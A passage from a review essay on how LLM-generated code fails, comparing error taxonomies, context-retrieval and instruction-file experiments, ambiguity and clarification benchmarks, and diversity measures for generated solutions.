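Li and colleagues also describe typical bad cases, with examples but no counts. Some modules were placeholders. For a class meant to steer a vehicle to a destination, one model wrote three appropriately named methods containing only `pass`, a Python statement that does nothing. Other modules were redundant. One design specified a function called `directory_to_markdown`, but the model wrote `generate_markdown_structure`, `write_markdown_file` and `parse_arguments` instead. That is an ordinary way to organise a small command-line tool, so it looks like a generic implementation.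 It is also a context misreading, because the prompt specified a different structure.

The clearest example of a generic implementation in the paper is "Chroma Auditor", a tool that was supposed to check the text and metadata stored in a database. The generated version could create and delete collections and clean up orphaned entries, which are routine database management functions, but it did no auditing. Li and colleagues suggest that technical detail in the long prompt may have hidden the main goal. It is equally possible that the model defaulted to what database tools usually do, and one case isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

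Some projects had all their parts but departed from the specified architecture. Models put responsibilities in the wrong layer, possibly because they interpreted "module" as a file rather than a logical unit. When Li and colleagues added related files to the prompt, models often merged that code and the new code into one module, although the diagram showed them as separate. In another project, two modules imported each other, so the program couldn't start. One school application accepted student registrations in two data formats but teacher registrations in only one.

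The accuracy of these labels depends on the people who assign them. Li and colleagues present one line as an execution error because it calls `decode()` on the result of Python's `check_output`, which they say is already a string. But `check_output` returns bytes by default, so the line is correct.

Logs of failed tests are a more reliable but cruder source. In 54.3% of the errors, the code ran but its result failed the test. Another 14.3% were type errors, which include calls with arguments that a function does not take, and 9.1% were syntax or indentation errors.

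### Checking whether the pieces fit

Sorting failed tests misses code that passes its tests and still doesn't fit the project. Mothukuri and Parizi (2026), in *The Patchwork Problem in LLM-Generated Code*, therefore start from rules that any coherent project should obey. By "patchwork" they mean code in which every piece looks fine but the pieces do not match. Their software turns a project into eight graphs, which record such things as which file imports which, which settings exist and which web addresses require a login. A failure is a broken rule in one or more graphs. The rule for names, for example, is that every reference *r* in a file *f* must lead to some definition *d*:

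∀ r ∈ refs(f): ∃ d such that resolve(r, f) = d

There are eight categories. Mothukuri and Parizi tested them on 336 pieces of generated code, with these results:

| Category | What is wrong | Findings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Symbol resolution | A name or import leads to nothing | 2 |
| Phantom internal API | A call does not match the project function's declared parameters | 3 |
| Dependency hallucination | The project does not list an imported package, or the package does not exist | 3 |
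| Build and configuration | The code needs a setting that the project does not declare | 12 |
| Resource coherence | A file path leads nowhere, a function can end without returning the promised value, or a data model lacks a field | 29 |
| Control flow | Some code can never run, or a loop never ends | 0 |
| Cross-file contracts | Two files disagree, for example about the name of a field | 18 |
| Security structure | A web address lacks the login check that similar addresses have | 0 |

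The framework relies largely on established static analysis tools for symbol resolution and mismatched calls. It combines such tools with custom checks for control flow, and uses purpose-built detectors for the remaining categories. The configuration detector finds every place where the code reads a setting from its environment, discards those with a fallback value or a check, and reports any remaining setting that is missing from the project's configuration files. The dependency detector takes each import that isn't part of the language, part of the project, or on the project's list of packages, and queries the public registry to see whether the package exists.

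The code came from two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which worked on 60 tasks from ten established projects. The detectors found 67 failures in 42 of the 336 outputs, or one output in eight. Type checkers caught two of the 67 failures, and tests and security scanners caught none. This is a strong argument for extra checks, but it doesn't mean that ordinary tools miss 97% of all structural failures, because the 67 include only those that these detectors can find.

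Tasks that cut across several layers of a project had about 45 findings per 100 outputs, compared with 16 for single-file tasks and 13 for other multi-file tasks. The types of failure also differed by model, with GPT-4o producing all 18 contract violations and Claude producing 22 of the 29 resource failures.

Each task came with up to four prompts. The number of failures rose when the prompt contained more code:

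| Code in the prompt | Outputs | Findings | Findings per 100 outputs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None, only the task | 96 | 8 | 8 |
| 2 to 5 files from the same folder | 96 | 17 | 18 |
| 10 files chosen by similarity | 72 | 24 | 33 |
| The 5 to 15 files that mattered | 72 | 18 | 25 |

The rows are not strictly comparable, since 24 of the tasks used only GPT-4o and the two smaller prompts. Configuration failures follow the pattern expected if missing context causes them, with 12 in the first three rows and none when the model had the right files. Resource failures went from none to 8, 13 and 8. A model given more code may write longer code that touches more of the project, which would give it more chances to break something, but Mothukuri and Parizi did not test this.

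The 18 failures in the last row are the best candidates for context misreading, because the relevant files were in the prompt. But eight of them fall under resource coherence, a category that includes functions that can end without returning a value. Those are ordinary bugs, because such a function contradicts its own first line.

Mothukuri and Parizi checked all 20 findings in the four smallest active categories by hand and confirmed every one. For the two largest categories, with 47 findings, they adjusted the detectors until the false alarms they had noticed went away, but they had no independent check.

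The dependency detector also relies on a Python package having the same name in the registry as in the code. The names usually match, but PyYAML is imported as `yaml`, so the detector can report a correct import as an error. This could affect the results of the second part of the study, in which the detectors reported 1,152 findings in 35 of 43 public projects written largely by AI. Dependency hallucinations were the largest group, with 474.

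Another 148 findings concerned settings. In one web application, seven of the eleven findings were undeclared settings for outside services such as Google Maps. Developers commonly keep secret keys out of public projects, so some of these settings may well exist on the server where the program runs. The study gives no figures for similar projects written by people, so it is hard to tell how much of this is specific to AI.

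The lack of security findings is weak evidence that the problem is rare. The detector reports an unprotected web address only if at least 90% of the addresses in its group have the same login check. In a group of nine with one unprotected address, the share is 89%, so the detector can report a single gap only in groups of ten or more. Small projects may have few groups that large. Mothukuri and Parizi offer another explanation, that most of these projects apply one login check to the whole application.

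Attempts to fix real bugs fail in a similar way. *Characterizing the Failure Modes of LLMs in Resolving Real-World GitHub Issues* (2026) describes partial fixes, which may make the failing test pass but leave related behaviour elsewhere in the project unchanged. One patch by Claude left out the deserialization logic, the code that turns stored data back into objects. Other patches changed more code than a local problem required. One of these copied existing code wholesale, which left the project with two versions to maintain.

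### 86,726 programs without a project

*Unreliable in Practice?* (Nogueira, Vieira and Campos, 2026), the largest of these studies, covers 52,669 programs that did not compile and 34,057 that crashed when run, for a total of 86,726. Seven models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the open-weight GPT-oss 120B, wrote them in C, C++, Java and Rust. The programs were solutions to 1,651 contest-style programming problems, and none belonged to a larger project.

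GPT-4.1 mini labelled the programs because there were too many to label by hand. On 600 programs that two experts had also labelled, its labels exactly matched theirs in 81% to 91% of cases, depending on the language and the type of error. The experts had agreed only moderately well about crashes before discussing them, with a kappa of about 0.62. The model tended to label a crash as an out-of-range index error when the error message was vague. Correcting for its known mistakes did not change the overall trends.

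With ordinary prompts, missing imports accounted for 56.6% of the compilation errors in C++, and values of the wrong type for about 43% of those in Java and Rust. In most of the languages, the most common crash came from reading past the end of a list or other structure. Nogueira and colleagues stress that every model made some of these elementary mistakes. The number varied widely between models, however. Missing imports accounted for 532 of Gemini 2.0 Flash's 571 compilation errors in C++, but only one of GPT-oss 120B's 102.

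The programming language affects which faults become visible. Numbers too large for their type caused 44% of the crashes in Rust and under 6% in each of the other three languages. Rust's debug mode stops a program when a number overflows, whereas programs in the other languages usually continue with a wrong value, so the models may not have made this mistake more often in Rust. Nogueira and colleagues left out programs that ran but gave wrong answers, so a C++ program could be excluded despite having the same fault as a Rust program in the collection.

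A single label also rarely covers everything wrong with a program. When models retried with the error message, they fixed about 80% of the missing imports, but only 12.4% of those programs then passed all their tests.

A contest problem comes with its full specification, and the solution is one file that reads input and prints an answer. The model has no project functions to overlook, conventions to break or configuration to contradict, so an "undeclared function" in this study can't be a project function that the model failed to find. If the online shop's credit check were in the collection, its `print()` call would not count as a failure. Its `ValueError` would count as a crash, but the label would not show that the shop has its own error type.

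The study does provide a baseline for careless errors. In one example, a C++ program by GPT-4.1 mini uses the number type `uint32_t` without including the standard header that defines it. That header almost certainly appears many times in the model's training data, so missing knowledge is an unlikely cause. Some of the undefined names in project code may also come from carelessness, even if the project context was missing as well.

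Models can default to familiar solutions even on self-contained tasks. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Molzam Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) ran six models on 865 tasks from four benchmarks and inspected the 114 that all six failed. In 45 of these, at least one model mistook the task for a different kind of problem. One HumanEval task asks whether a string of square brackets contains a valid sequence with one pair nested inside another. All six models used the standard check for balanced brackets, which is a very common exercise but doesn't answer the question.

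A more capable model can fail more tasks than a weaker one. On the hardest of the four benchmarks, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 109 of 148 tasks and Llama 3.3 70B failed 101, although Claude did much better on the other three. One task required a scan of every address in a network range. Claude skipped the two addresses that programmers conventionally leave out, while Llama followed the wording and passed. In a real project, people might prefer Claude's version. Molzam Sharifloo and colleagues also found tests that required particular column names in an output file, although the prompt did not mention them. A failure on such a test results from missing context and is weak evidence about the model.

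### One error under six taxonomies

The invented call to `generate_default_schema()` would get a different label in almost every one of these studies:

| Taxonomy | What its categories describe | Likely label |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wang and colleagues | The kind of mistake and its place in the code | Undefined name |
| Tambon and colleagues | How the code departs from the prompt | Hallucinated object |
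| Zhang and colleagues | The source of the fact that the code contradicts | Dependency conflict |
| Li and colleagues | The stage at which the generated project fails | Execution error |
| Mothukuri and Parizi | The rule that the project no longer obeys | Symbol resolution failure |
| Nogueira and colleagues | The error that the compiler or running program reports | Undeclared function |

These labels are all reasonable, but their percentages can't be compared. Tambon and colleagues' 9.57% for hallucinated objects and Zhang and colleagues' 11.26% for dependency conflicts come from different models and from tasks with different dependencies. The categories also differ, since an invented library function could count as a hallucinated object but not as a dependency conflict. None of the models was released in 2026, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often current agents make each mistake.

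Zhang and colleagues' categories come closest to separating project errors from other errors, because they classify each error by the fact the code contradicts. They don't record whether the model had that fact. A second label recording this would separate the schema call from the archive path, which now share a category. The prompt conditions in Mothukuri and Parizi's study provide part of this information, and He and colleagues' benchmark is designed to provide it, since each task runs both with and without the extra rule.

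None of the six studies has a separate category for generic implementations. The shop's `ValueError` in place of `OrderRejected` might count as a broken cross-file contract, since Mothukuri and Parizi's definition includes wrong error codes. But their detector for that category searches for only four patterns, such as mismatched field names, and this is not one of them. The `print()` in place of `audit()` breaks no rule in any of their graphs. Zhang and colleagues might classify it under non-functional requirements, along with style and inefficient code, but only if some other fault had made the program fail. If the tests never checked the audit log and the rest of the function worked, most of these researchers would not have examined the program.

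## Experiments that change the context or the requirement

One way to tell missing context from context misreading is to give a model the same task twice, with the relevant fact in only one of the prompts and everything else unchanged. In the shop example, both prompts would contain the credit-limit requirement, but only one would contain the `Money` class. There are four possible outcomes:

| Without `Money` in the prompt | With `Money` in the prompt | Likeliest explanation |
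| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses floats | Uses `Money` | The first error was missing context |
| Uses floats | Uses floats | The second error is a context misreading |
| Uses `Money` | Uses `Money` | The model guessed or inferred the fact |
| Uses `Money` | Uses floats | Chance, or the extra code distracted the model |

One pair of runs proves little, because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. Researchers therefore repeat the comparison over many tasks and report the net change in the pass rate. If extra context fixes twelve tasks and breaks seven others, the number of passing tasks rises by only five.

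The second row is harder to establish when the only evidence is a failed test, because a program can fail for reasons unrelated to the added fact. For example, a model could use `Money` correctly and still compare the wrong two amounts. He and colleagues avoided this problem by testing their extra rule separately from the repair, but most experiments give the whole program a single score.

### Adding snippets from the project

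After classifying CoderEval failures, Zhang and colleagues ran an experiment that changed the context. In the baseline, six models received only each function's signature and docstring. In the other condition, they also received ten snippets that a simple search program had selected from the same project.

The program moved a 20-line window through every source file in steps of two lines, so the first snippet held lines 1 to 20 and the next held lines 3 to 22. A 1,000-line file yields 491 snippets. The researchers excluded the original function and the code after it to keep the answer out of the prompt.

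The program then reduced the task description and each snippet to a set of words, ignoring order and repetition, and compared the sets using the Jaccard index. This is the number of words that two sets share, divided by the number of different words in the two sets together:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The request "reject orders above the credit limit" has six words. One snippet in the shop, from a settings form, might contain the words `the`, `credit`, `limit`, `form`, `label` and `save`. The request and this snippet share three of nine distinct words, for a score of 0.33. A second snippet, containing `raise`, `OrderRejected`, `audit` and `customer`, shares no words with the request and scores 0, although it is the one needed for the task.

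Pass@1 rose for all six models, but never by much:

| Model | Signature and docstring | With ten snippets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 10.40% | 12.61% |
| CodeLlama | 2.17% | 5.22% |
| DeepSeekCoder | 3.04% | 3.91% |
| CodeGen | 1.30% | 2.61% |
| StarCoder2 | 0.04% | 2.61% |
| PanGu-α | 0.04% | 1.74% |

Each of the 230 tasks is worth 0.43 points, so GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about five tasks and CodeLlama gained seven. The two scores of 0.04% are odd because they equal a tenth of a task. Each could represent one success in 2,300 answers, if the model answered every task ten times, or they may be misprints.

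The search method is probably one reason the gains were small. It can miss useful code that uses different words, and it can return nearly the same code several times because neighbouring windows share 18 of their 20 lines. Ten consecutive windows cover only 38 different lines. The precaution against leaking the answer also removed any helper functions that the project defines further down the same file.

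Even a perfect search would have left many failures unfixed, because about three quarters of the conflicts in Zhang and colleagues' classification concerned the task's requirements or general knowledge. A program with two conflicts also still fails if the snippets resolve only one. The researchers call the improvement modest and the method preliminary.

It is also unclear how much of the gain came from supplying missing facts. In one successful case, GPT-3.5 Turbo stopped calling `self.items.popitem()`, which did not exist in the project, and correctly used `self.pop()`. In another, CodeGen switched from `replace` to `splitlines`, which the task needed. Both `replace` and `splitlines` are part of standard Python, so the snippets probably helped there by showing how to do the task.

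A third condition, with all the right code in the prompt, would show how many failures remain. Gu and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Ding and colleagues in which models tended to misuse context like this. The `convert_camel_to_snake` completion, in which a model guessed a function's name wrongly, comes from that study. Gu and colleagues present it as a bad answer despite correct context, but they also attribute the error partly to incomplete retrieval, so it isn't purely a misreading.

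### Small changes with the whole file in the prompt

Chong, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs be Effective Code Contributors?*, gave models much more context. They took 212 past changes from eight open-source C projects, including the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library wolfSSL, and asked GPT-4o, Ministral3 14B and Qwen3-Coder 30B to make them again. Of the changes, 187 fixed bugs and 25 added a small function. Each change affected a single function, and the median bug fix was four lines long. The prompt contained the developer's description of the change, the function's name and the entire file from before the change. Each model had one attempt at each change.

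Among 157 changes with a usable test suite, the paper's results list 14 patches from GPT-4o that did not compile, 40 from Ministral3 and 59 from Qwen3-Coder. These counts are uncertain because the introduction gives a range of 2 to 32, and the 59 seem to include wolfSSL changes for which Qwen3-Coder produced nothing because the files were too long for the researchers' laptop.

Of the patches that Chong and colleagues could test, between 71.8% (Ministral3) and 86.7% (GPT-4o) passed. This sounds much better than it is, because the projects' tests often did not cover the change. All 56 of GPT-4o's FFmpeg patches that went through the test suite passed. When two PhD students read the code, they judged only 10 of its 75 FFmpeg patches correct. Their verdicts for all eight projects add up as follows:

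| Verdict | GPT-4o | Ministral3 | Qwen3-Coder |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 69 | 34 | 48 |
| Wrong solution | 76 | 105 | 76 |
| Does not compile because of undeclared names | 29 | 21 | 13 |
| Changes nothing | 15 | 26 | 47 |
| Fixes only part of the problem | 14 | 7 | 9 |
| Deletes unrelated code | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| No verdict listed (all wolfSSL) | 0 | 13 | 14 |

At least one of these failures is a clear misreading. A function in Collections-C, a library of data structures, returned the wrong element, and the developer wrote in the description that the correct one was at index `p`. The original fix replaced `index` with `p`. GPT-4o instead changed how the code calculated `p` and used a field, `deque->head`, that does not exist, even though the file in the prompt included the full declaration of `deque`.

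Other undeclared names are harder to classify. When asked to return the size of a JSON object, GPT-4o and Ministral3 both called `hashtable_size()`, which does not exist in the project. A C project can define a data structure in a different file from the code that uses it, so the models' input may not have included the code that shows how this one stores its size.

Some successes may also come from memorised fixes. Twenty of GPT-4o's 69 correct patches were identical to the developer's, although there is often only one natural way to write a four-line fix. On FFmpeg, GPT-4o succeeded with 7 of 45 changes from before its training cut-off and 3 of 30 from after it. Memorisation would explain the higher success rate on older changes, but the numbers are too small to establish it.

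Chong and colleagues also found that success depended on file and function size. Files averaged 1,317 lines when GPT-4o succeeded and 4,972 when it failed. Functions averaged 50 lines when it succeeded and 106 when it failed. The researchers recommend keeping files under about 600 lines and functions under 56.

But they never varied how much of the file the model received, so this is only a correlation. The wolfSSL files have up to 125,527 lines, and an encryption library differs from a small library of data structures in many ways besides file length. Measuring the effect of length would require asking a model to make the same change twice, once with the whole file and once with only the function.

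### Agents that find their own context

*ContextBench* uses expert markings of the necessary code to measure how much of it an agent finds on its own. To check the markings, the team gave GPT-5 only the marked code and had it attempt the repair several times. If at least one attempt passed the tests, the team counted the marked code as sufficient. Otherwise, other experts repeated the marking.

| Model | Share of necessary lines retrieved | Share of retrieved lines that were necessary | Pass@1 | Cost per task |
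| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 61% | 30% | 47% | $0.45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59% | 37% | 53% | $0.76 |
| Devstral 2 | 40% | 49% | 40% | $0.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31% | 53% | 36% | $0.38 |

Of the four models, those that found more of the necessary code also solved more tasks, but this is hard to interpret because the better models may simply be better at everything. Some of the lines marked as necessary are also not strictly necessary, since Claude Sonnet 4.5 missed 41% of the marked lines on average and still solved more than half of the tasks.

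Before submitting a change, each agent had to list the code it considered essential. *ContextBench* reports a "usage drop", which measures how much of the code an agent retrieved was missing from this list. The drop was 0.18 for GPT-5 and 0.20 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 0.43 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.44 for Devstral 2. This is only indirect evidence of misuse, because an agent can use code without listing it.

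Better search did not reliably lead to better repairs. The simplest of five agents running on GPT-5 searched with ordinary shell commands. It had the best F1 for finding files (0.63, against 0.39 to 0.54 for the others), yet three of the other four solved more tasks. *Agent Retrieval Bench* (2026) scores only the search. Given an error trace or a planned edit, for example, a tool must rank the project's files. One score measures how much of the needed code fits into a fixed number of tokens, because an agent can't read everything.

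The pass rates are a poor guide to what the best agents can do now, because all four models date from 2025 and *ContextBench* deliberately favours tasks that few earlier agents had solved. Newer models don't necessarily score much higher on a different set of tasks. In *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?*, GPT-5.5 passed 53% to 59% of its runs and Claude Sonnet 4.6 53% to 56%, but that set also includes tasks chosen because GPT-5.5 sometimes failed them. These scores are more useful for comparing conditions within an experiment than for ranking models across experiments.

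### Adding an instruction file

Project facts can also reach an agent through an instruction file such as `AGENTS.md` or `CLAUDE.md`. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) tested these files with four agents, including Claude Code running Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Codex running GPT-5.2. The agents worked on 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of real bug reports from projects without such files, and on 138 new tasks from 12 less popular Python projects whose developers had written one. Each agent attempted every task without a file and with one it had generated. It also attempted the new tasks with the developers' file.

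Generated files lowered the success rate by 0.5% on SWE-bench Lite and 2% on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4%. None of these changes was statistically significant. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) says the same experiment showed that instruction files tend to reduce success, but these figures don't support that claim.

The increase in cost was clearer. Generated files raised the agents' costs by 20% on SWE-bench Lite and 23% on the new tasks. With the developers' files, the average cost per task rose from $1.15 to $1.30 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from $0.38 to $0.54 for GPT-5.2.

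The agents did follow the instruction files. They used `uv`, a tool for managing Python packages, 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. Some of that difference may reflect which projects use `uv`, but agents with a file also ran more tests and read more code than the same agents without one. Project overviews didn't help agents reach the relevant files any sooner. GPT-5.1 mini also wasted steps looking for an instruction file that was already in its prompt.

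The files could change the code without changing the score. Gloaguen and colleagues had a model rewrite the new tasks with precise specifications and write tests that should accept any implementation with the right behaviour. That makes the benchmark fair, but a generic implementation also passes, so an instruction to follow a project convention may not affect the score. Zhu and colleagues measured whether the code followed the convention, and found that a written rule made a large difference.

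*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* found no clear effect on success either. With the instruction file always in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6's success rate rose from 53% to 56% of runs, and GPT-5.5's fell from 59% to 57%. But the study used only 17 tasks, so it could easily have missed an effect. Its simulation shows that it would have detected even a 30-point effect only 57% of the time, and that reliably detecting a 10-point effect would take about 120 to 200 tasks.

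One of its projects does show how a file can save time. The file for opshin, a compiler, includes a warning that the full test suite takes more than 20 minutes. Claude ran the whole suite an average of 3.7 times per run without the file and 2.4 times with the file in its prompt, and the average run became 23% shorter. This result comes from a handful of tasks and the author found it only afterwards, so it is a plausible example more than a measured effect.

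It could still help explain why studies disagree about running time and token use. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Lulla and colleagues in which an `AGENTS.md` file was associated with 28.6% less running time and 16.6% fewer tokens. A file that prevents a slow mistake can save more time and tokens than it takes to process, while a list of folders that the agent would have found anyway only adds text to process.

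Voria and colleagues turned individual instructions from 268 repositories into scripts that check whether a change complies, and applied the scripts to 6,541 changes made by agents. Agents complied more often than not overall, but they followed some instructions consistently and others practically never. The study didn't test agents without the instruction files, so some of the compliance may be coincidence. For example, an agent that always writes type annotations will comply with an instruction to write them even if it never reads the instruction.

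### Making the requirement ambiguous

Researchers can also hold the context constant and change the requirement. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, define a requirement as ambiguous if it has two plausible interpretations that call for different behaviour. If F₁ and F₂ are the functions that the two interpretations describe, there must be at least one input x for which they give different results:

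F₁(x) ≠ F₂(x)

The team started with 1,304 clearly worded Python tasks from the HumanEval+ and BigCodeBench benchmarks. They used DeepSeek-V3 to write four ambiguous versions of each task, 5,216 in total. People spent more than 246 hours checking 1,312 of these.

| Source of the ambiguity | Example | Two readings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A word | Keep the strings that contain a "pattern" | The exact text, or a regular expression |
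| The grammar | "Sort the list and return the unique elements in it" | The result is sorted, or it isn't |
| The meaning of a phrase | Remove "duplicate occurrences" from 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 4, 5 | 1, 3, 5 or 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| A missing detail | Return "the product of the digits" of 3526 | 15 from the odd digits, or 180 from all of them |

Six models released between March 2023 and January 2025 each generated five answers to every version. The tests stayed the same, so any change in the score came from the wording or from chance. Pass@1 fell by 7.22 points on average.

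That average probably overstates the effect. On the BigCodeBench tasks, GPT-4 lost between 27 and 32 points for every type of ambiguity, while no other model lost much more than 10. Such a uniform drop looks like the result of a technical problem, perhaps in how the software processed GPT-4's replies. Without those results, the average loss is about 4.4 points.

The tests also accept only the original meaning. In the last example in the table, the original task asked for the product of the odd digits. Once the word "odd" is removed, a model that multiplies all the digits follows the prompt but still fails. This is closer to missing context than to a misunderstanding, and a human programmer would probably write the same code.

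The conflict rate avoids part of this problem by measuring whether answers agree with each other. Two answers conflict if at least one test gives a different outcome for them. Five answers form ten pairs, so if four behave alike and one differs, the rate is 4 out of 10, or 40%. On the HumanEval+ tasks, ambiguity raised the rate from 14.09% to 28.29% for GPT-4 and from 6.83% to 17.45% for DeepSeek-V3. Each model therefore interpreted the same sentence less consistently. Answers from different models already conflicted in 30.60% of pairs when the wording was clear, and this rose only to 36.45% when it was ambiguous.

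Yang and colleagues suggest using such disagreement as a warning. If a developer asks for several versions of the credit check and the versions treat an order exactly on the limit differently, the requirement probably needs another sentence. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all the versions can share the same wrong assumption and, for example, reject an order from a school.

### Asking a question or choosing a reading

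When a requirement is ambiguous, a developer can ask what it means, but a model that has to reply with a program must pick one reading, often without mentioning the others. Yang and colleagues' main test gave the models no chance to ask, so it measures how much guessing hurts the results, not how readily a model guesses.

In a separate test, the models had to say whether each requirement was ambiguous. When a model answered yes, it was right only about half the time. For each type of ambiguity, the test had as many clear requirements as ambiguous ones, so a model that always answered yes would be right just as often. Claude 3.5 came close to always answering yes. In one set, it flagged every requirement with an ambiguous phrase, and its precision of 50.3% implies that it also flagged about 99% of the clear ones.

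*Ambig-SWE* (2025) found a similar weakness in agents that repair real projects. Its version of SWE-bench Verified omits important details from the bug reports, and it separately tests whether a model notices the gap, asks a useful question and uses the answer. The models struggled to distinguish complete instructions from incomplete ones.

In *SWE-Clar* (2026), an agent can question a simulated client before it builds software from scratch. The client is another model with access to the complete requirements, and a third model checks each reply for accuracy and for details that the agent didn't ask about. The benchmark scores the agent's understanding of the requirements separately from its software, which helps distinguish poor questioning from poor programming. But the instructions tell the agent to clarify important details, so the test doesn't show whether it would have asked unprompted.

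More questions aren't always better, because somebody has to answer them. If p is the probability that the model's preferred reading is wrong, L is the time lost when it is wrong, and q is the time needed to answer a question, then asking is worthwhile when:

p × L > q

Suppose a wrong guess takes an hour to fix and a question takes the developer three minutes to answer. Asking then saves time on average if the guess has more than a 5% chance of being wrong. If one task in 20 has a harmful ambiguity, an agent that asks about all 20 uses an hour of the developer's time to save an hour of rework, while an agent that asks only about the ambiguous task uses three minutes. Flagging nearly every requirement, as Claude 3.5 did, therefore removes most of the benefit.

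Whether the model should ask questions depends heavily on how much harm a mistake would do. Twenty questions are worth asking if a wrong guess would cancel customers' orders, but even one can cause a long delay if an agent working overnight has to wait until morning for the answer. The model can instead choose a reading and state the assumption, which is quicker and is one of the precautions that Yang and colleagues recommend. This works only if someone reads the statement before using the code.

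A question also has to ask for information that matters and that the user can provide. *Asking What Matters* (2026) studies both conditions. It measures how much each kind of information matters by computing Shapley values on 700 incomplete software tasks. A Shapley value is the average amount that one kind of information adds to success, taken over every order in which the kinds can be added. In an invented example, an agent solves 20% of tasks with neither an error message nor the steps that reproduce the bug, 40% with the message alone, 30% with the steps alone and 60% with both. The message adds 20 points when it comes first and 30 when it comes second, so its value is 25. The steps add 10 points when they come first and 20 when they come second, so their value is 15. An agent that may ask only one question should therefore ask for the error message, if the user has it.

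*CONTRA* (2026) tries to filter out unnecessary questions. Its software proposes several questions, discards those that are irrelevant or that the requirement already answers, and uses each reply to decide whether to ask another. In tests with agents running on GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, it balanced asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones better than the other methods did. An earlier method, ClarifyGPT, looks for disagreement among several generated programs, much like the warning sign that Yang and colleagues propose. *CONTRA* reports that ClarifyGPT asks many unnecessary questions.

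An agent working on the shop has no need to ask which error to raise, because it can find `OrderRejected` by searching the project. It would be worth asking whether there are customers whose orders are never rejected, since the exception for schools isn't written down anywhere.

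## Measuring how generic generated code is

An agent that asks the right questions about the credit limit may still write the check the way most public code does. It is hard to say how often this happens, because people call code "generic" for at least four different reasons and each needs its own measure:

| Why the code seems generic | In the shop | What to measure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every attempt looks alike | Ten answers contain the same `if` statement | How much the answers differ from one another |
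| It follows a popular default | `ValueError` and `print()` | How often answers use a particular language, library or construct |
| It leaves a gap | The comment `# check the limit here` replaces the check | How much of the expected code is present |
| It ignores what the project has | A new function does the same job as `audit()` | How many of the suitable existing functions the code calls |

These measures can easily disagree. Ten identical credit checks could all call `audit()`, and ten very different ones could all use floats.

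### How much solutions differ

A simple diversity score is the average distance between pairs of solutions. The distance between solutions i and j is 1 − sᵢⱼ, where sᵢⱼ is their similarity on a scale from 0 to 1. For n solutions, the average covers all n(n − 1)/2 pairs.

Suppose three programs add up a customer's unpaid orders. One uses a `for` loop, one uses Python's `sum()`, and one has the database do the addition. The similarities here are invented:

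| Pair | Similarity | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Loop and `sum()` | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Loop and database | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| `sum()` and database | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The average distance is (0.1 + 0.7 + 0.7) / 3 = 0.5. That number doesn't show how many approaches there are, so researchers also use the Vendi score, which runs from 1 if all n solutions are identical to n if they have nothing in common. It arranges the similarities in an n × n matrix with ones on the diagonal, divides the matrix by n and takes its eigenvalues λ:

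Vendi = exp(−Σ λ ln λ)

In the example, the eigenvalues are about 0.69, 0.28 and 0.03, which gives a score of 2.07. The score is close to 2 because the loop and `sum()` are nearly the same approach.

In *DivAlgo*, Jangra and Muresan (2026) used both scores to compare models with people. They started from 11,690 contest problems with correct human solutions and kept only the solutions in C++. For each problem, they used two similarity measures that take little compute to pick out pairs of dissimilar-looking solutions, then had language models judge whether the algorithms differed. This left 7,623 problems, each with two contrasting human solutions and a larger pool of human solutions for comparison. The contrast is sometimes slight, since 675 of the pairs had identical labels when another model labelled each solution's general approach, techniques and data structures.

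The experiment covered 24 models, 22 of them with downloadable weights. Each model wrote 50 solutions to each of 1,000 test problems, and Jangra and Muresan scored only the solutions that passed every test. Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest Vendi score of the models, 4.84, while the human solutions scored 14.27. A larger set can reach a higher score, so it is fairer to compare equal numbers of model and human solutions. On that comparison, Gemini scored 4.18 and the human solutions scored 13.29, which puts Gemini at 31% of human diversity.

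This percentage is a poor way to rank models, as a few rows from the same results show:

| Model | Attempts that passed | Solutions compared per problem | Model's score | Human score | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 80.9% | 24.7 | 4.18 | 13.29 | 31% |
| Phi-4 | 31.4% | 18.5 | 3.22 | 8.79 | 37% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 2.7% | 10.6 | 3.26 | 4.63 | 70% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.9% | 7.8 | 3.04 | 3.59 | 85% |

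Qwen2.5 0.5B almost never solves a problem, yet its code looks nearly as diverse as people's. It has few correct solutions to compare, and they probably come from easier problems. The comparison also depends on the score used. By average pairwise distance, Gemini scores 0.175, which is 47% of the 0.374 for people.

The similarity measure is also rough. It comes from a small model that Jangra and Muresan trained on other language models' judgements. Given one pair of programs that six larger models judged alike and one pair they judged different, the small model rates the first pair as more similar about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. This error probably doesn't explain a gap as large as the one between Gemini and people, but it may explain small differences between models.

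Prompts can close much of the diversity gap between model and human solutions. When Gemma 4 31B was shown its earlier solutions and told to find a fundamentally different approach, its diversity score rose from 4.14 to 8.83, while its pass rate fell only from 76.8% to 74.2%. On the 412 problems with at least 25 correct solutions each from humans and the model, it reached 70.5% of human diversity. Raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.2 increased the score only from 3.42 to 4.58.

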